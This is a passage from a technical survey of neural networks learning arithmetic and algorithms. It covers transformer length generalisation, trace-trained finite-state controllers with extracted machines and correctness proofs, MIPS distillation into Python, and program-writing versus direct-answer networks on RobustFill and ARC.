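The revised range is reasonable for adding two numbers but too high for multiplying two long numbers, where the best ratio of tested length to training length is 2 or less, at much lower accuracy. The highest ratios also come from the shortest training lengths, so they are not evidence that a network trained on 1,000 digits would reach 7,000. The self-trained networks went from 10 digits to 75 in ordinary addition, a ratio of 7.5, but they had trained on every length in between.

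All these ratios are small next to the Neural GPU's 100 on random binary numbers, or the thousands of digits that small recurrent controllers reach after training on a few digits. The transformers' figures share a weakness with the Neural GPU's, because both come from random test numbers, which almost never contain long carries. Reversing the answer probably reduces the risk of failure on long carries, because the model can then recover the carry from the previous column.

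### When a transformer should generalise

In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some RASP operations gather information from other positions, as attention does, and others change the value at each position, as neurons do. Among other restrictions, RASP-L forbids arithmetic on position numbers.

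Copying and reversed addition have short programs of this kind, while ordinary addition is harder to express. The self-training results fit this ranking, since reversed addition needed no filter and self-training on ordinary addition collapsed without one. Fan and colleagues extended the idea to tasks that can be solved by repeating a short program but not by running one once, and their loops helped on these tasks. Hou and colleagues built their Turing machine simulation without position arithmetic for the same reason.

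A short program for a task does not guarantee that a transformer will generalise well to longer numbers. A six-layer transformer can carry out any procedure that a one-layer transformer can, but in the position coupling experiments the six-layer network generalised slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper networks learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

Bingbin Liu and colleagues had studied such shortcuts in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), and carrying in addition shows how they work. Each column clears an incoming carry, sets it or passes it on. Two neighbouring columns together also have one of these three effects, so a network can combine columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, as the parallel adders of Ladner and Fischer do. Six rounds cover 64 columns and seven cover 128. Liu and colleagues proved that a shortcut like this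 exists for every finite-state machine, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For many machines, a fixed number of layers is enough.

In a sum of two numbers, the carry into a column depends only on the nearest lower column whose digits do not add up to 9, and attention could find that column in one step if it were sharp enough. Combining columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, is also a correct method, but a six-layer transformer that has learned it will be right up to 64 columns and wrong on some longer sums. Perfect accuracy on shorter numbers therefore doesn't show that a transformer has learned a method that works for every length.

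Cho and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Feng and colleagues about arithmetic expressions and equations of growing length. The proof shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't output the answers directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. If it writes out the steps, a constant size is enough.

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues trained thousands of networks on 15 tasks and tested them on longer inputs. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the machine they need, and the machines differ in their memory. The lowest tasks, such as parity, need only a finite-state machine. Higher tasks need a stack, from which a machine can remove only the item it added last, and tasks above those need a tape. LSTMs generalised on finite-state tasks and on some that require counting, but only networks with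 a stack or tape attached generalised on tasks further up. Transformers failed to generalise even on some of the lowest tasks, including parity.

Later work supports the need for memory but shows that memory is not enough. A Turing program gives a transformer a tape made of text, and Papazov and colleagues got their longest results by giving recurrent controllers an unlimited grid. But Wei also tried transformers on the two-dimensional table of digit products from which his 321-weight network learned to multiply. He trained five models on single steps: three transformers with different position information and two other designs. All five predicted single steps perfectly, but their accuracy fell to 0% beyond the training lengths when they had to run many steps in a row. He attributes the transformers' failure to the softmax in attention, which divides a fixed total among all the cells, so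 the shares learned on a small table are wrong on a large one.

### Why long multiplication stalls

In long multiplication, the answer digit in column *k* depends on every product of one digit from each number that belongs in that column or a lower one. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the running total as

`t(k) = Σ a(i) b(j) + r(k−1)`, summed over all *i* + *j* = *k*

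The answer digit is the last digit of *t*(*k*), and the remaining digits are the carry, *r*(*k*). For 99 × 99, the first total is 81, which gives the digit 1 and a carry of 8. The second is 81 + 81 + 8 = 170, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 17. The third is 81 + 17 = 98, so the answer is 9801.

Writing the answer backwards helps less in multiplication than in addition. An addition carry is 0 or 1, and the network can recover it from the digit just written. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the carry can be as large as 35, and each answer digit gives only the last digit of a column's total. Carries of 7 and 17 produce the same answer digit, so the network has to recompute the lower columns or store their totals somewhere.

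Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four heads on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with all digits reversed. Trained on questions and answers alone, it got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

The network quickly learned the two lowest digits of the answer and the highest, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. The fourth-lowest digit depends on ten products, all of which the network has to combine. If it leaves out one product of two random digits, the last digit of the total changes 73% of the time. Learning the products one at a time therefore helps little until nearly all are in place, which may be why gradient descent got stuck. Bai and colleagues found that changing an early input digit often had no effect on middle answer digits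 that depend on it, which confirmed that the network had not learned which inputs matter.

They then trained the same small network with "implicit chain of thought". At first, the training text included the full working. Each pass through the data removed eight more symbols from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. After 13 passes, the network got 100% of test products right without writing any steps.

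In the first layer of this network, each head mostly attends to one pair of digits, one from each number, and the network stores information about their product at the position it is processing. By the time the network writes an answer digit, earlier positions hold the products it needs, and the second layer collects them. The network represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. This structure is related to the circles that transformers use for short sums.

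To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues also trained the network to predict the running total *t*(*k*) at each answer digit. With this second target and no written steps, the two-layer network reached 99%. It had already been large enough but had lacked a training signal about the intermediate value. In both successful cases, someone who knew long multiplication supplied that signal.

Wei disputes the usual view that multiplication is a long-range dependency problem, calling the dependency a mirage created by writing the numbers in a row. He is right that the difficulty depends on the layout, since multiplying with his table takes only local steps. But his network was given all the digit products, whereas the transformer of Bai and colleagues had to compute them itself and combine them in two layers.

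A model that succeeds on numbers of a fixed length hasn't necessarily learned a method that works for longer ones. Wei notes that other researchers raised accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9%, but only at that length, by combining reversed output, more layers, a curriculum and balanced training data. Bai and colleagues studied only products of two four-digit numbers.

### Language models, calculators and code

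General language models have an extra disadvantage. Many of them read long numbers in groups of up to three digits, counted from the left, so the group that contains a given column depends on the number's length. Bai and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 90B failed to multiply two four-digit numbers. McLeish and colleagues wrote in the same year that even the strongest commercial models struggled with sums of up to 100 digits without tools. By late 2025 some commercial models solved multi-digit multiplication, though Bai and colleagues note that they may have been calling tools.

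A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has a scratchpad, so the limit on consecutive steps no longer applies, but it has more chances to make a mistake. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 digit products. If a model gets each one right 99.99% of the time, independently, it gets them all right about 37% of the time, and errors in the additions would lower that further.

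If the model sends the problem to a calculator, it only has to copy the two numbers into the request and the result into its answer. That is about 400 digits, and at the same reliability per digit, the model copies them all correctly about 96% of the time. The calculator does the arithmetic on hardware with discrete states, so longer numbers only give the model more to copy. Writing a short program has the same advantage and also works for tasks that no calculator can do.

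A transformer that multiplies in its own layers is doing program induction, while a language model that writes multiplication code is doing program synthesis. Correct code works on numbers of any length, but the model can misread the problem, choose the wrong algorithm or write a faulty program. McLeish and colleagues cite earlier tests in which language models with a code interpreter still made mistakes on algorithmic tasks.

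## Arithmetic and a universal interpreter learned exactly from traces, 2025 to 2026

When a language model sends a sum to a calculator, discrete hardware does the arithmetic. Papazov and colleagues instead trained small networks to do the arithmetic themselves on a grid of exact symbols. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to another cell. After training on sums of numbers with at most three digits, some networks added 5,000-digit numbers without a wrong step. The researchers then extracted finite-state machines from the networks and proved that the machines add correctly at every length.

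### What examples alone cannot teach

The choice of training data goes back to Gold's 1967 work on learning functions from examples. In his setting, a learner receives inputs paired with their correct outputs, one pair at a time, and proposes a program after each. Every possible input eventually appears. The learner succeeds "in the limit" if it settles on a correct program after finitely many wrong proposals, even if nobody can tell when that has happened.

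Gold proved that no algorithm succeeds in this sense on all computable functions. For any learner, one can construct a function that defeats it. The function outputs 0 until the learner proposes a program that gives 0 for the next input, outputs 1 for that input, and then repeats this pattern forever. A computer can calculate this function by simulating the learner. A learner that succeeded on all computable functions would always eventually propose such a program, because a function that outputs only 0 from some point on is computable. Its proposals would therefore be wrong infinitely often. Gold also showed that letting the learner choose the inputs does not help.

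The theorem concerns a single method that must work for every computable function, so it doesn't rule out learning addition from sums and their answers. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* proves that input-output pairs are enough for every function computable in polynomial time, which covers addition and multiplication. The learner can try pairs of a program and a time limit, from the smallest up, and keep the first that gives the right answers in time. Without a time limit, it can't distinguish a slow program from one that will never answer. Traces remove this difficulty for every computable function, partly because a trace shows how many steps the computation took.

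### Traces that hide the expert's state

Each trace used by Papazov and colleagues lists the symbol read, the symbol written and the move at every step, but leaves out the expert's state. They compare this to watching a teacher at a blackboard, where students see where the chalk is, what it writes and where it goes next, but not what the teacher is thinking.

Their expert for binary addition is a hand-written program with 11 states. The sum starts on one row of the grid, and the expert puts a marker under the last digit of the first number. It then erases the last digit of the second number, walks back to the marker along the row below, adds the digit to the number above the marker and moves the marker one column left. It repeats this for each digit of the second number, then erases the plus sign and the marker. Adding 1 and 1 takes 26 steps, including these six:

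| Step | Read | Write | Move | Expert's state (not in the trace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | blank | down | at the last digit |
| 10 | blank | blank | left | holding a 1 |
| 11 | blank | blank | left | holding a 1 |
| 12 | marker | marker | up | holding a 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | left | holding a 1 |
| 14 | blank | 1 | down | carrying |

The right action at step 13 depends on a digit that the expert erased four steps earlier and that no longer appears anywhere on the grid. The learner therefore has to keep the digit in its own state. With 5,000-digit numbers, the expert crosses 5,001 blank cells while holding each digit. If the learner's state leaked like the leaky adder's, it could lose at most about 0.014% of its weight per cell and still preserve the digit.

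These traces contain less information about the algorithm than those in earlier work. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter's traces included the division into subprograms, and the scratchpads of Hou and colleagues explicitly included the Turing machine's state.

A trace is still enough, in principle, to identify any program of this kind. If each symbol read is treated as an input and each write and move as an output, learning the program becomes a matter of finding a finite-state transducer that fits the pairs. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* uses this reduction to prove that traces get around Gold's barrier. It also proves that no algorithm can calculate from a machine's description an amount of trace data guaranteed to be enough to learn it, even for machines that run in linear time. Gold showed in 1978 that a small set of strings would be enough if the learner could feed the transducer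 any string. But on a grid, the machine's own moves determine what it reads next, so it may use some of its rules only after a very long computation.

### One matrix for each symbol

Papazov and colleagues' controller is a Differentiable Finite-State Transducer, or DFST. Its state *h* is a vector of *d* real numbers. It has three matrices for each symbol *x* that it can read:

`h(t) = A[x] h(t−1)`

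`write scores = B[x] h(t−1)`

`move scores = C[x] h(t−1)`

The model writes the symbol with the highest write score and makes the move with the highest move score. Training adjusts the entries of the matrices and the starting vector. The binary adder has four symbols (0, 1, plus and blank), five moves (including stopping) and a state of 11 numbers, giving it 891 weights.

The two-state carry machine needs only 2 × 2 matrices. The state is a pair of weights, the first on "no carry" and the second on "carry", and each input is a pair of bits. This is simpler than the trained controllers, which read one cell at a time. With a semicolon between the rows, the matrices are:

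```
A[0,0]   = [1 1; 0 0]     (all weight to "no carry")
A[1,1]   = [0 0; 1 1]     (all weight to "carry")
A[mixed] = [1 0; 0 1]     (no change)

B[0,0] = B[1,1] = [1 0; 0 1]
B[mixed]        = [0 1; 1 0]
```

The top row of *B* gives the score for writing 0 and the bottom row the score for writing 1. For 0111 + 0001, the run is:

| Bits read | State before | Scores for 0 and 1 | Bit written | State after |
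|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 0, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) |

The leaky adder is the same machine with `A[mixed] = [1 0.01; 0 0.99]`.

Each update only multiplies the state by a matrix, so the state after any number of steps is a product of matrices applied to the starting vector. A computer can multiply neighbouring pairs of matrices in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on, so training on a long trace takes few consecutive steps. Ladner and Fischer's parallel adders use the same method.

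Many different sets of matrices give the same behaviour, because changing the state's coordinates and adjusting the matrices to match leaves every action the same. A trained controller's state therefore need not be a list of zeros with a single 1, so extracting a program from it takes some work.

### From three digits to 5,000

Papazov and colleagues initialized every *A* matrix to the identity and set *B* and *C* to zero. Gradient descent then reduced the squared error between the controller's scores and the expert's choices. For each arithmetic task, they ran nine training schedules with different lengths and warm-up periods.

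| Task | Weights | Traces | Longest numbers in training | Test length | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 | 5,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 | 5,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 2 of 9 |

To pass, a controller had to choose every write and move correctly on ten random pairs of numbers of the test length and on every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, a total of 14 problems in binary and 110 in decimal. In binary, adding 1111…1 to itself is a harder test here than for the carry machine, because the grid expert begins by adding a single 1 to 1111…1, so a carry has to travel the whole length of the number.

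The ratio of test length to training length is about 1,700 for addition and 200 for multiplication. The transformers in the previous section reached a ratio of 7 at best, but they had to produce each digit of the answer much more directly. The grid expert makes 5,000 round trips of about 10,000 steps each to add two 5,000-digit numbers. If every digit is a 1, or every digit a 9, the addition takes 50,070,010 steps, and the successful controllers got every step right. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers of this kind takes 15,012,991 steps.

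The researchers tested the maximum length first and stopped if the controller passed, so they did not check every shorter length. A controller that fails only on certain patterns of digits could also pass the test.

Success depended on the training schedule. Longer training did not always help, and low training loss did not guarantee a correct controller. All nine binary adders passed random problems at 5,000 digits, but four failed on problems with repeated digits, the same weakness that Price and colleagues found in the Neural GPU. In a separate run with regular checks, the controller handled random numbers of 5,000 digits after 200,000 updates, but it handled repeated digits only up to a length of 2,630. After 300,000 updates both limits had fallen below 1,300, and after 400,000 both reached 5,000 and stayed there.

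An ordinary recurrent network and a GRU, a recurrent network with gates, also passed both binary tests after training on the same kind of traces, so the DFST design is not essential. The size of the network's state doesn't have to match the expert's number of states either. The expert for binary addition has 11 states, but adders with 8, 14 or 17 numbers in their state passed, and only the one with 5 failed.

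In the 2025 workshop version, Papazov and colleagues tested addition on numbers of up to 3,850 binary or 2,450 decimal digits, and multiplication on numbers of up to 600 binary or 180 decimal digits. They found no errors before running out of graphics memory at those lengths. They relied on tests alone until the 2026 paper, which added the interpreter, the extraction and the proofs.

### A learned interpreter

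A universal interpreter is a fixed machine that can run any program written down for it. In Papazov and colleagues' version, the grid holds a table describing a Turing machine, with that machine's input on the row below. Each entry in the table lists a current state, the symbol read, the next state, the symbol to write and the move. The expert interpreter has only 15 states and uses three bookmarks that the head can jump to. The first marks the simulated machine's position on its input, the second marks the part of the table for the simulated machine's current state, and the third marks the instruction the expert is decoding.

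To simulate one step, the expert marks its place on the input and jumps to the table. It finds the row for the symbol it has just read, then compares the code for the next state with the codes in the table, one character at a time. At the match, it reads what to write and where to move, then jumps back to the input to write and move.

A controller with 4,335 weights learned this from 75 traces of five Turing machines, including one that computes parity and two that shift a string by one cell, on inputs of at most five symbols. It was right at every step on inputs of 500 symbols, for those machines and five others, including machines that reverse or copy a string. The longest run, on the copying machine, took 15,316,822 steps. Two of the ten tests also used a larger simulated machine, with 502 states instead of 7 in one and 2,001 instead of 21 in the other.

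All three controllers that trained for 500,000 updates passed all ten tests. The three that trained for 250,000 each failed at least one.

It is not very surprising that the network can run unfamiliar machines, because every machine uses the same few operations of searching the table, comparing codes and jumping back. The researchers supply the program, and the network has learned to execute it. The hard part is executing it without a single mistake, since one wrong jump would usually ruin everything after it.

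### Wrong controllers that fit every short trace

A controller can match the training traces without learning the expert's procedure. Papazov and colleagues built an adder with 14 states that behaves exactly like the expert, except that it counts the digits of the first number as it passes them and stops at the fourth. For 1111 + 1, it stops after four steps and leaves the sum unchanged. On all 196 pairs of binary numbers with at most three digits, it matches every step of the expert's traces. A multiplier with 38 states (the expert has 32) also matches every trace with numbers of up to five digits, but stops at the sixth digit.

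Training could have produced controllers like these but mostly did not. The researchers trained adders with states of 22 and 33 numbers and multipliers with states of 64 and 96, all large enough to represent them. Five of the six large adders and five of the six large multipliers passed the strict test. Nobody knows whether the two that failed had learned something like the counting machines.

Papazov and colleagues take this as evidence that gradient descent, with this design and starting point, favours rules that keep working at greater lengths. They leave the reason open. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the starting matrices leave the state unchanged whatever the controller reads, so by default the model treats the fourth digit like the third. A counter would need a different state after each digit, and fitting the traces doesn't require one.

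### Why no test length is enough

Suppose two finite-state transducers read a given string, and one has *n* states and the other *m*. If they ever behave differently, they do so on some string of at most *n* + *m* − 1 symbols. For grid machines, Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take two machines and calculate a length *L* such that, if they agree on all inputs up to length *L*, they agree on all inputs.

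The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. For any program, one can build two grid machines that both simulate it for as many steps as their input has symbols. The machines finish with different actions if the program stops within that time, and with the same action otherwise. They therefore agree on every input exactly when the program never stops. If an algorithm could calculate *L*, one could decide whether the program ever stops by running both machines on every input up to length *L*, which would contradict Turing's result.

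The result means that passing a test at 5,000 digits, or at any other length, does not in general prove that two machines agree. It does not rule out a proof for a particular pair, but that proof has to use the structure of the controller.

A trained network is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine, because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. But 11 numbers of 32 bits each have about 10^106 possible combinations of values, too many to check one by one.

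### Extracting a smaller machine

Papazov and colleagues used two methods to extract a machine of manageable size. Neither uses the expert's hidden states.

In one method, the researchers record the vectors that occur while the controller runs, link any two within a distance *ε* of each other, and treat each connected group as one state. If the same state and symbol lead to two different groups, they merge those groups. If a group would need two different actions for the same symbol, *ε* is too large, so they halve it and start again. A state has no rule for a symbol that never occurred with it in the recorded runs.

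The method extracted machines with 22 states for binary addition, 52 for decimal addition, 61 and 182 for multiplication, and 44 for the interpreter. The expert machines are smaller, with 11, 19, 32, 108 and 15 states respectively. In binary addition, for example, the extracted machine has separate states for the first digit of the input and the digits after it, while the expert machine uses one state for both.

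The other method needs a variant of the controller, the Softmax DFST. This variant applies a softmax to each column of its matrices, so a column holds the probabilities of the next state, the symbol to write or the move. After ordinary training, the researchers train for 5,000 more updates with an extra penalty on each column:

`penalty = 1 − Σ p²`

A column with entries 0.7 and 0.3 has a penalty of 0.42, one with 0.99 and 0.01 has a penalty of about 0.02, and only a column with a single 1 has a penalty of zero. The researchers increase the weight of this penalty by a factor of 10^10 over the 5,000 updates, a process they call annealing. Taking the argmax of each column then gives the machine, which has 17 states for binary addition, 52 for binary multiplication and 28 for the interpreter. This rounding changes little because the columns are already almost exact, unlike those in the logic-gate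 networks described earlier.

The softmax variant could not fit even small sets of decimal arithmetic traces, because the probabilities quickly became extreme, the gradients vanished and learning stalled. In binary arithmetic, it passed the strict tests only when its state had two or three times as many numbers as the expert has states.

### Eight proofs

The two methods produced eight machines, five from clustering and three from annealing. Each has a proof that it performs the same steps as the expert on every valid input. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, Papazov and colleagues verified them, and computer programs checked the finite parts.

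Each proof divides the expert's work into phases, such as "walking left while holding a 1"; binary addition has 27. The proof lists which states of the extracted machine can occur in each phase, then checks that for every possible reading, both machines write the same symbol, make the same move and enter the same next phase. The clustered binary adder needed 50 of these checks and the decimal multiplier 1,509.

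The checks cover every length only if the phases describe everything that can happen, which an argument about the grid establishes. For addition, after the expert has processed *k* digits of the second number, the digits left of the plus sign hold the first number plus the value of those *k* digits, and the marker has moved *k* columns to the left. For 111 + 101, or 7 + 5, the number on the left starts at 7 and is 8, 8 and 12 after the three rounds. The pattern holds at the start and each round preserves it, so it holds for numbers of any length.

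For the interpreter, the proofs show that both extracted machines correctly simulate every Turing machine that uses binary symbols, on every nonempty input. The clustered machine fails on an empty input because it has no rule for a blank cell at the first step. In 2017, Cai and colleagues proved trained sorters and adders correct, but their training traces divided the algorithm into recursive subprograms, so the network's state did not last beyond a single call.

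### From the machine back to the network

The proofs cover the extracted machines. Papazov and colleagues need extra assumptions to extend them to the networks the machines came from, and they have evidence for these assumptions but no proof.

For the clustered machines, the assumption is that recording more runs of the network would never change the extracted machine. In support of this, the machine for binary addition stopped changing after 4 of 100 recorded runs, the one for binary multiplication after 42 of 100 and the one for the interpreter after 23 of 100. The machine for decimal multiplication was still changing at run 1,870 of 2,000, and 1,645 of those runs used inputs the researchers chose to cover the steps of the procedure. The addition runs used numbers of at most ten digits, so they give little evidence about a slow drift that would appear only in longer sums.

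For the softmax controllers, the assumption limits how far the state can drift from a vector with a single 1. Each action must beat its rivals by a sufficient margin:

`margin > leakage + 2 × rounding error`

Leakage is the total difference between the network's state and the exact one, and it has to stay below a fixed limit however long the run is. If it does, the argmax picks the right action every time, just as errors smaller than half the margin did not change the answer in modular addition.

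In exact arithmetic, the assumption can't hold for addition at every length. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so every blank cell moves a little weight from each state to all the others. While the adder holds a digit, it multiplies its state by the same matrix at every blank cell, so the vectors for "holding a 0" and "holding a 1" converge. With long enough numbers, at least one of these vectors must drift past the limit.

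The drift is very slow, however. In the annealed adder, the largest entry in every column is above 1 − 1.2 × 10^-7. Even if a state lost that much weight at every cell, it would take about 5.8 million blank cells to lose half of it. Longer annealing shrinks the stray entries to about 10^-45, the smallest positive numbers that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, and the computer then stores the large entry as exactly 1. At that point rounding keeps the state in place, so the network is reliable because its numbers are not truly continuous.

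### Distilling networks into Python

Extraction can also produce readable source code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) described MIPS, a method that automatically turns a trained recurrent network into a Python program. MIPS searches for the smallest network that gets every test answer right, simplifies its weights, groups the vectors in its hidden state, and then looks for short formulas that connect the groups.

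For binary addition, the network received one pair of bits at a time. About 10,000 recorded vectors fell into four tight clusters, which is what two bits would produce. MIPS tried every way of labelling the clusters with two bits and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the output and the other the carry. Rewritten with clearer names, the program is:

```
carry = 0
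for each pair of bits x, y:
    write x xor y xor carry
    carry = 1 if x + y + carry > 1, otherwise 0
```

This is the carry machine. Michaud and colleagues proved by hand, using the verification language Dafny, that it correctly adds any binary numbers.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 test tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that later ones have far surpassed, solved 30. The researchers had dropped every task on which no network reached 100% accuracy, so in all 30 failures MIPS could not extract a program from a network that had passed its tests. It failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7. Sometimes noise blurred the clusters, and the table of rules had a few wrong entries. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information in continuous quantities, so there were no clusters to find.

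MIPS needs no expert, only the correct output at each position, so it could in principle find an algorithm that nobody has written down. But its networks read the input once and have no external memory, so they cannot multiply numbers of arbitrary length. Papazov and colleagues' controllers can, because the grid serves as external memory. However, someone had to write a correct program for each task before training, and the networks recovered the part of that program that the traces left out.

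A discrete method might recover it too. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* proposes building a tree from all the recorded traces, treating each node as a separate state, and repeatedly merging the two states whose continuations overlap most without contradiction. This method can't learn every machine, but every function that is computable on all inputs has some machine whose traces it can learn from. Its running time grows as the fourth power of the number of recorded steps, which might be manageable for 25 short addition traces but not for 10,000 multiplication traces of up to several hundred steps each. Papazov and colleagues did not compare their controllers with this method, so it is unclear whether the smaller tasks needed gradient descent.

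## Writing the program or acting as the program: string editing and grid puzzles

Each controller in the previous section learned one algorithm. A spreadsheet user needs a different rule for each task and has only a few examples of each rule, so researchers train one network on many other tasks and then give it the new examples. The network can write a program that fits the examples or produce the missing answers directly. Several groups have trained similar networks both ways, which makes it possible to measure the effect of writing a program.

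### Editing strings

In *RobustFill*, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) made the first large comparison of this kind, using 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets. Each task had ten pairs of input and output strings. A network saw four pairs and had to produce exactly the right output for the other six inputs. In a typical task, "January" becomes "jan", "February" becomes "feb" and "March" becomes "mar", so "April" should become "apr".

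One network read the four pairs and wrote a program in a small language of string operations similar to FlashFill's. For the months, the program takes the first three characters and lowercases them. Ordinary code then ran the program on the new inputs. The other network had almost the same design, but it also read the new input and output the answer directly, one character at a time. Only a few hundred real tasks existed, so both networks trained on examples generated from 256 million random programs.

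The network that wrote programs solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 53% for the network that answered directly. Most of the difference came from checking the programs against known examples. Devlin and colleagues ran the first network's 100 best guesses on the four known inputs and discarded any program that gave a wrong output. When they used only its top guess, the first network did about as well as the second. A network that answers directly produces no program to test on the known examples, and generating more candidate answers did not help it.

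A better design with 1,000 guesses per task reached 92%, compared with 34% for the best earlier neural system. FlashFill in Excel also scored 92%, but its developers had worked on this same set of tasks.

A written program tends to be right on all six outputs or on none. It got some but not all outputs right on fewer than 10% of tasks, compared with 33% for the network that produced outputs directly. When Devlin and colleagues counted single outputs instead of whole tasks, the program-writing network's lead shrank from 28 points to 10. Filling a whole column requires every row to be right, but a tool that suggests one cell at a time can be useful even if it sometimes errs.

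### A typing error in an example

People make mistakes when they type examples. In one task, the user typed "Smith, Jhn" as the output for "john Smith". FlashFill looks for a program that reproduces every example exactly, so a typo like this rules out the program the user wants. When the examples contained one or two wrong characters, FlashFill solved 6% of the tasks, while RobustFill solved 80%.

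To cope with errors, Devlin and colleagues added random typos to the training examples and chose the program whose outputs needed the fewest character changes to match the examples, rather than requiring an exact match. Both kinds of network then lost only about two percentage points of accuracy for each wrong character.

The second change doesn't require a neural network. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes conventional search methods that also pick the program with the smallest mismatch, some with a proven limit on the error rate. Neural synthesizers usually tolerate noise better than symbolic ones, but a purely neural synthesizer doesn't guarantee that its program is correct.

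### Coloured grids

String tasks suit a language of string operations, but no language is such an obvious fit for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). François Chollet published ARC in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid, usually with two attempts. A grid has up to 30 cells on each side and ten possible colours. The rules involve things like symmetry, counting, or objects that fall and bounce.

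Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained two versions of Llama3.1-8B on these puzzles. One writes a Python function that turns the input grid into the output grid, which they call "induction". The other writes the output grid directly, cell by cell, which they call "transduction". Kant calls these methods program synthesis and program induction, so "induction" has opposite meanings in the two papers.

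To get enough training puzzles, Li and colleagues wrote Python programs by hand to solve 100 ARC puzzles, along with a second program for each puzzle to generate new input grids. A language model then varied and recombined these programs, and running the results produced 100,000 new puzzles with known solutions. Both networks trained on these puzzles.

Their scores were close, but most of the puzzles one network solved were ones the other missed. To check whether this was luck, the researchers retrained both versions from many random starts. Networks of the same kind solved much the same puzzles whatever their start.

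A larger version used 160 handwritten solutions and up to 400,000 generated puzzles, 100,000 of them for the direct network only. Its scores on ARC's 400 public validation puzzles were:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Writing programs, 20,000 tries per puzzle | 38% |
| Answering directly | 29% |
| Answering directly, with extra training on each puzzle's examples and re-ranking of the answers | 43% |
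| Programs first, then direct answers if no program fits | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| Best person | 97.8% |

The combined score is 14 points above the better direct network's and 19 points above the program-writing network's, so each solved many puzzles that the other could not.

Written programs did better at counting, exact calculation and rules that combine several ideas. Direct answers did better where the rule depends on a visual judgement, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical, which is easy to see but hard to define in code. The direct network also did well on ConceptARC, whose puzzles each illustrate a single idea and so don't require combining several.

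The main strength of written programs was again that they could be checked against the examples, but this took a lot of compute and missed some errors. About 9% of the programs that fitted every example still gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Roughly half of these errors were on puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote could remove them. A scaled-down version that tried only a few hundred programs per puzzle solved 4% of the private test puzzles by writing programs and 18% by answering directly.

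Devlin and colleagues had found written programs better overall, and two differences between the tests may explain why Li and colleagues did not. The designers of RobustFill's language chose its operations to suit the tasks, whereas some ARC rules are hard to write in any programming language. RobustFill's test also required six correct outputs per task, while ARC usually requires one or two, which favors a network that is often right but inconsistent. Li and colleagues point out that the two methods should converge with unlimited training data, because both networks could represent any rule.

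### A rule stored as a vector

A direct network can't check its rule because it never produces an explicit one. In *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024) represented the rule as a vector of 256 numbers, which the network could test. In their Latent Program Network, an encoder turns each example pair into a vector, and a decoder produces an output grid from a vector and a new input grid. The average of the example vectors is the first guess at the rule.

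The system then improves the guess by gradient steps on the examples, leaving the weights of both networks unchanged:

`z ← z + α ∇ Σ log p(y(i) | x(i), z)`

Here *z* is the vector, α is the step size, ∇ is the slope with respect to *z*, and *p* is the probability that the decoder gives the correct output *y*(*i*) for the example input *x*(*i*). As a toy example, suppose the vector is one number, and the decoder moves a coloured square that many cells to the right. The examples show a move of 3, and the encoder's first estimate is 2.2. If each step halves the error, the estimate becomes 2.6, then 2.8, then 2.9. It never reaches exactly 3, but the decoder outputs one colour for each cell, so a small error in the vector need not change the answer.

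Macfarlane and Bonnet first tested this on grids in which a blue cell marks where to draw a pattern, with a different pattern for each task. A small version of the network solved 8.6% of tasks with its first guess, 85.4% after five gradient steps and 99.5% after 100. Picking the best of 250 random guesses near the first one gave only 10.2%, so the improvement came from following the gradient. The network had also taken one gradient step for each task during training, and without that its score after 100 steps was 67.5%.

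The gains were smaller on ARC. A network with 178 million weights, trained on variations of ARC's training puzzles, solved 7.75% of the evaluation puzzles with little search and 15.5% with more. Adjusting all the weights of a comparable network to each puzzle's examples gave about the same result at the highest budgets. Li and colleagues' networks scored much higher, but they were about 45 times larger and had been pretrained on a lot of code and text.

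Macfarlane and Bonnet blamed the narrow range of training rules and suggested discrete representations, which would be easier to combine. They and their colleagues followed that suggestion in the system they published in 2026, which learns its own language of tokens.

### One small network, many times over

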